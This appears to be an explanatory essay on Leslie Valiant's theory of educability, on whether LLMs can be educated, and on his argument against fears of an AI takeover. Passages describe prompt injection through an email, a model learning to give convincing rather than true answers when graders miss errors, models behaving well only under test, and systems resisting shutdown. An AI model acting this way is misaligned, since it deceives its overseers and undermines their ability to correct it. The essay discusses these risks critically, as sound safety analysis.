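Valiant proposes to measure educability with a test, lasting an hour or even a semester, that scores only what people learn during it. The subject would have to be artificial or very obscure, so that earlier knowledge didn't help. Sean Carroll objected on Mindscape that one can never be sure someone hasn't thought about something similar, and Valiant agreed that this makes the test hard to design. Valiant told Remarkable People that "we haven't had any studies", and in December 2024 he still listed whether a meaningful test is possible as an open question. Psychologists could build on existing "dynamic" tests,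 which teach people during the session and measure how much they improve.

A test of all three pillars might use invented plants. People would first sort pictures until they could recognize a "dax" (pillar A). They would then read, once, that daxes are poisonous unless soaked overnight (pillar B). Finally, they would see an unlabeled plant go straight from the garden into a pot and say whether the meal was safe (pillar C). If scores only rose and fell with IQ, educability would add little to intelligence, the concept Valiant wants to replace.

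Testing people wouldn't show that educability is unique to them, however. For that, researchers would need a version of the test for animals that uses demonstrations instead of sentences, and Valiant would have to say in advance how difficult that test should be. Otherwise, if an animal passed, he could dismiss it as only slightly educable.

### Nothing checks whether a lesson is true

Valiant said on Mindscape that defining educability made him appreciate a weakness he hadn't fully seen before. People can absorb a theory, combine it with others and act on it, but educability includes no way to check whether the theory is true. Part of this weakness is unavoidable. A physics student can't repeat all the experiments behind quantum mechanics, and someone who hears about an event on the other side of the world usually can't go and look.

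Valiant calls checking a belief against the world *belief verification*. Suppose a child hears that swallows spend the winter at the bottom of ponds, as many Europeans once believed. The child could compare this with swallows seen in the past, chain it with the belief that birds drown under water and notice a contradiction, or visit a pond in January. The pillars therefore supply the tools for verification, but nothing makes the learner use them. Valiant also designed Robust Logic to tolerate contradictions. This lets a mind work with imperfect knowledge, but it can also protect false beliefs, because a learner who notices a contradiction doesn't have to give up either belief.

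Verifying beliefs is slow and often impossible, so people mostly rely on *belief choice*, accepting or rejecting a belief based on its source or its fit with what they already believe. Valiant cites the psychologist Paul Harris's work for experiments in which two adults give a child different names for an unfamiliar object. Up to the age of three, children believe the more familiar adult, even if that adult has previously given objects names the child knew were wrong. By five, they prefer a less familiar adult with a better record. Between two strangers with similar records, they tend to believe the one culturally closer to them, for example in accent.

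Five-year-olds thus have a sensible policy, but it works only if they can check some of what a person says, which is easy for the names of familiar objects and much harder for political claims. Choosing beliefs by how well they fit existing ones keeps out nonsense when the existing beliefs are mostly true, but it also leads some people to reject well-supported science because it seems counterintuitive. Valiant also cites Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which most participants obeyed an instruction to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. These experiments are weaker evidence about belief, because a person can obey an authority without believing it is right.

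In *Why Education Should Be Humanity's Central Focus*, Valiant argues that evolution left humans vulnerable to false information because our ancestors could safely trust what their senses told them about food, warmth and shelter. This is a better explanation of why people trust their eyes than of why they trust their teachers. Anyone who could give instructions could also give false ones, so lying is probably about as old as teaching. Appearances in nature can also be misleading, as harmless flies that look like wasps show. Valiant's other explanation, that distant events are inherently hard to verify, is more convincing because it applies to any educable creature, whatever its history.

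### Teaching people about their own gullibility

Cummins quotes Valiant's warning that education does not automatically "cure the evils of the world", and mentions his example of the highly educated Germany that started the Second World War. Valiant wants people to learn how propaganda works and how easily they themselves believe things. He thinks concentrating on deepfakes would be a mistake, since older methods could fool people too. He also wants education to have a scientific foundation, as medicine has in biology. Researchers can find out which teaching method works best in one classroom but often can't predict whether it will work in another.

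This is sensible, but a lesson about propaganda is itself instruction that students must decide whether to believe. A propagandist can also teach people to recognize propaganda, and then call every honest newspaper propaganda. If students became more suspicious of everything, they would also learn less in subjects such as physics. Valiant acknowledges that nobody yet knows much about which parameters, including belief choice, education can change. Teachers of a course on propaganda would have to show that their students rejected more false claims afterwards without also rejecting more true ones.

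## Whether machines can be educated, and whether fears of AI are misplaced

Valiant intends educability to be a goal for engineers as well as a description of people. In the Harvard Gazette's *When we say ‘smart,’ what do we mean?*, he predicted that humans will eventually be unable to claim they are fundamentally different from machines.

In 2024 Valiant thought machines still had a long way to go. On the podcast Remarkable People he said that ChatGPT did only one of the three things educability requires, learning from examples. On Mindscape he said that LLMs might by luck be doing something beyond predicting text, such as reasoning, but that this was hard to prove and probably not the case.

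By May 2026 Valiant had changed his mind about chaining. In *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, he says that most LLMs can now answer questions such as whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine, and he presumes that they do it as people do, by chaining rules they learned separately. He now objects that nothing guarantees this chaining is sound. Engineers have good reason to trust an LLM to write fluent prose, because they trained and tested it on that, but they have no comparable theory of how often its chained conclusions will be right.

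### Labeling who did what to whom

Valiant's remedy is to label the text before training. An ordinary LLM has to work out from the raw words that Bob insulted Joe and that Sue likes Joe. Valiant would have a separate language analyzer work this out first. It would label "Bob" as *insulter*, "Joe" as *insulted* and *liked*, and "Sue" as *liker*. The LLM would then train on the words and labels together and learn to predict both.

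With these labels, the condition for revenge becomes a check on three places in the text:

[Bob: insulter] & [Joe: insulted] & [Joe: liked] & [Sue: liker]

If all four parts hold, the system predicts that Sue will take revenge and that Bob will be her target. The names could appear anywhere, so the full rule joins many such conditions with "or" to cover the possible positions. Valiant proved in 1984 that a learner can find rules of this form in polynomial time if the number of parts in each condition has a fixed limit, which makes a core set of relational rules learnable.

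The labels also take up little space. For each relation between two things, such as "insulted", the original version of Robust Logic recorded every possible pair of objects, which means 100 million entries per relation in a text of 10,000 words. Valiant hopes that the new scheme would need about ten labels per word or fewer.

However, the labels don't record who is paired with whom. Suppose the text also mentions that Joan likes Bill. Joan is now a *liker*, as Sue is, and Joe is still both *insulted* and *liked*. The condition therefore holds for Joan too, and the rule predicts that she will avenge Joe, even if she has never met him. Valiant's proof covers only scenes in which no relation occurs twice, which excludes most stories.

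He replies that a system trained on real text would learn a different function, one that had passed tests on such cases. This is plausible, but it makes the proposal much less appealing, because the proof applies to the simple rule and not to the function the system would learn instead.

Chaining also makes learning harder. Combining two rules produces conditions with more parts, and in the worst case the best methods known take time that grows exponentially with the number of parts. In a passage of 1,000 words, a four-part condition could involve up to 1,000⁴, or a trillion, combinations of positions. Valiant points out that related words are usually close together. If they were always within 20 words of each other, there would be about 20⁴, or 160,000, combinations.

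He also hopes to save energy. In a *transformer*, the design behind most current LLMs, the work grows as dN² + d²N, where N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and d is how many numbers represent each one. With N = 10,000 and d = 4,000, that is about 560 billion steps. If labeled text allowed a simpler design whose work grew only as dN, the total would be about 4 billion, even if the labels multiplied the work by a hundred. In an ordinary transformer, feeding in ten times as many tokens would make the dN² part a hundred times larger. But nobody has shown that a simpler design would be good enough.

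Valiant says the scheme still needs experiments. He and Loizos Michael published a small forerunner in 2008, in which chaining learned rules made guesses at missing words slightly more accurate. They labeled subjects, verbs and objects, parts of speech, and words that stood near each other, but did not use the new coding. Such a small gain is weak support for redesigning LLMs, especially since many researchers believe that general learning methods applied to raw data are hard to beat. Valiant answers that reasoning matters most in novel situations, where there is little data to learn from.

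Soundness can also be achieved by checking the chain afterwards. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's LLM, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Robust Logic could not have guaranteed such a proof, because even with one error per million steps, the error bound for 17 million steps is far above 100 percent.

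Valiant allows for this in the abstract of a May 2026 talk, listed on ACM EIGTRUST's *Webinar Speakers*. He writes that people can correct an LLM's errors where they have another way to verify its output. Mathematicians have such a way, and programmers often do. But no proof checker can determine whether Bob will stop speaking to Sue, so Valiant's proposal matters most for everyday reasoning about the world.

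### Learning a language from a book

A critic can object that LLMs already learn from the instructions their users give them. For example, a user can invent a card game, paste its rules into an LLM and play against it right away.

Researchers have tried a harder version of this with Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no presence on the internet. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues (2023) gave LLMs material from a Kalamang grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of letters it shared with a correct translation. The best LLM scores were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 model translated into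 Kalamang about as well as that person.

These scores don't show that the LLMs understood the grammar. Seth Aycock and colleagues found in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2025) that almost all the benefit came from the book's example sentences rather than its explanations. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports a similar result for Manchu. The study matched 26 grammatical features with passages from two grammar books and gave the model the passages relevant to each sentence. They did not help much, though an explanation seemed useful in some cases.

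Learning from example sentences is closer to pillar A than to pillar B. Translation may be a poor test of instruction because examples supply so much of what a translator needs, whereas a model playing a new card game has only the rules. Training may also narrow the gap. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) describes training that rewards models for making better use of the language materials they are given.

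For pillar C, the important question is whether LLMs can combine facts they learned separately. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans (2025) tested this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They trained LLMs on invented facts, such as who a fictional person's spouse was and where that spouse was born, and then asked where the first person's spouse was born. The models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, failed when they had to answer immediately, but could combine the facts if they wrote out the intermediate step. They could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one without writing out that step.

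This fits Valiant's description of "chain-of-thought" reasoning, in which an LLM writes out its steps, as chaining between one prediction and the next. It also supports his view that LLMs can chain, since his definition doesn't require a learner to do it silently.

### Does a lesson count if it is gone tomorrow?

Whether LLMs have pillar B depends largely on whether they retain what they are taught. Training sets an LLM's *parameters*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The rules of the card game affect the model only while they are in its input, and a new session starts without them. Rothman, summarizing Valiant's book, writes that it is as though the minds of AI systems "freeze on graduation day". In *The Parameters of Educability*, Valiant describes instruction as taking in a procedure and applying it thereafter. An LLM that needs the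 rules again in each new session doesn't meet that description.

Valiant's formal model of pillar B supports the opposite view, however. A universal Turing machine doesn't change when someone gives it new instructions. The instructions are on the tape beside the input and are lost when someone replaces the tape. An LLM with a rulebook in its input is in nearly the same position, as is a person with severe amnesia who can follow a recipe but won't remember it an hour later. It would be odd to say that this person can't take instruction, even though they couldn't complete law school.

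Engineers can also save information from an LLM's input for later use. The simplest method is to save notes and put them back into the input. *Cartridges* (2025) describes a way to compress a long document into a small file that the LLM can reload when needed. Training the file only to predict the document's text worked badly. When researchers instead trained it on practice conversations about the document, generated by the LLM, the results matched those from having the document in the input, with about 39 times less memory. *SIEVE* (2026) instead trains the model's parameters on written material, including about 50,000 tokens of the Kalamang grammar. Neither method is quite the one-time instruction Valiant has in mind, but human students also need practice to learn what they are taught.

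Pillar C requires a system to find relevant knowledge as well as store it. An assistant with 10,000 saved lessons has to pick out the right one, which may have no words in common with the problem. For example, a question about Aristotle's coffee machine is unlikely to mention the relevant fact, which is when coffee reached Europe. A good test would teach a system two things on different days, then later set a problem that needed both without mentioning either. If an LLM with saved notes passed such tests reliably, it would be hard to deny that the whole system was educable.

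### Choosing what to teach a machine

Valiant doesn't think making machines educable would settle what they should learn. He said on Remarkable People that an LLM can already have a political orientation because of the text people chose to train it on. An educable machine would also need lessons, and people disagree about which beliefs to teach each other. His book has a section called "The Challenge of Teaching Materials". On Mindscape, he warned that people could very easily teach such machines to do bad things.

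A teachable machine also needs a policy for belief choice, which determines whose lessons it accepts. Suppose an assistant that reads its owner's email opens a stranger's message containing the words "forward all invoices to this address". If the assistant takes instructions from any text it reads, it will forward them. Security researchers call this attack *prompt injection*. One bad lesson could also reach a million assistants, far more than the students in a classroom, because a company can copy a machine as often as it likes.

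### Why Valiant thinks fear of a takeover is misplaced

Valiant accepts that people may misuse AI and that there will be accidents. What he rejects is the *singularity*, the idea that machines will become superintelligent in ways people don't understand and then take control. His argument, which he gave in similar forms on both podcasts and in the Harvard Gazette, has three premises:

1. Machines will become more capable along lines that people understand, namely learning, reasoning and taking in theories.
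2. People can manage a technology they understand by taking sensible precautions, as they do with chemistry and new drugs.
3. Machines will take over only if people let them.

When Guy Kawasaki asked whether AI or mankind was the greater threat to human survival, Valiant answered "Mankind."

Two other Turing Award winners disagree with Valiant about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton expects AI systems to be much smarter than people soon, according to *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Yoshua Bengio has warned for several years that superintelligent systems could threaten humanity's existence, particularly if they deceive people or try to preserve themselves.

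### Understanding the training and understanding the result

Valiant is right that engineers understand how an LLM learns, at least in outline. They choose the training goal, and PAC learning explains why more data improves predictions on similar cases. But they can know this without knowing what the LLM has learned. For example, a robot that has learned to recognize elephants by their tusks gets excellent scores when every elephant it is shown has tusks, but fails to recognize one without them.

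The same thing could happen with a machine's goals. Suppose engineers reward an AI system whenever human graders approve of its answers. It might learn to give true answers, or answers that graders find convincing. If the graders catch every mistake, both policies earn the same reward. The policies lead to different behavior only when the system can give a false answer without being caught, which is when the difference matters most. The podcast Clearer Thinking raises the same problem of how anyone could tell real safety from surface obedience without inspecting a system's learned objectives.

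In his 2026 paper, Valiant concedes that "we do not and cannot suppose" that the learning algorithm would learn exactly the rules he describes. He doesn't discuss AI takeover, but the concession bears on it. If a designer can't say exactly what a system will learn about revenge, it is hard to see how he could be sure what goals it will learn.

Valiant could reply that, as he told Remarkable People, chemists don't understand all of chemistry either, and that his own approach would make a machine's reasoning more explicit. This is a good argument for building such machines, but it lends less support to his confidence about current LLMs, which work differently.

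### Whether ordinary precautions are enough

The comparison with drugs doesn't require complete understanding, since doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown what the drugs do. But a drug acts the same way in a trial as afterwards. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and his co-authors warn that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model could behave well only when someone is testing it. Drug companies also have to satisfy an outside regulator, and Bengio argued in Fortune (2025) that independent third parties should look more closely at AI companies' safety methods.

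Bengio also said that even a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe such as extinction would be unacceptable. His remark isn't evidence that the chance is that high, but it does show that Valiant must prove a takeover is extremely unlikely before he can call the fear misplaced. A comparison with chemistry can't prove that, and Valiant also compares AI to nuclear weapons, which are not a reassuring example.

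However, both men think that precautions could work, though Bengio thinks people still have to invent some of them. He told Goldman (2026) that his recent research had made him more optimistic about AI safety "by a big margin". His nonprofit, LawZero, aims to build "non-agentic" AI, which would not pursue goals of its own, to help keep other systems safe.

Valiant could add that people often learn from accidents which precautions they need, as a laboratory changes its rules after a spill. This works if the accident is small and people can still correct what went wrong, but it would not help against a system that could prevent people from shutting it down.

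### What it means to let machines take over

The claim that machines will take over only if people let them is almost true by definition if "letting" includes failing to stop them. It is reassuring only if it means that people will be able to choose deliberately and will probably choose well.

Competition could prevent that. Suppose a bank lets an AI system approve loans without human review, and its rivals do the same to keep up. After a few years machines control most lending, though nobody ever decided that they should. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a similar trap for AI companies at a meeting in New Delhi. He believes that the head of every leading company wants to "disarm" but can't do so "unilaterally", Fortune (2026) reported, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its head. Hinton worries about the race between the United States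 and China and has suggested that countries work together on safety research, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*

Valiant told Remarkable People that it would be "absurd" to give a machine control without being sure what it would do. He could add that competition is a human failing, which is why he considers mankind the greater threat. But if competition makes people hand over such control, they have reason to fear the result, whoever is to blame.

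Valiant's own theory also gives a reason to doubt that people would refuse to give machines control. He thinks humans absorb theories easily and are bad at checking them. A machine that could teach physics well could probably also make a persuasive case for letting it run the power grid, and most listeners could not check it.
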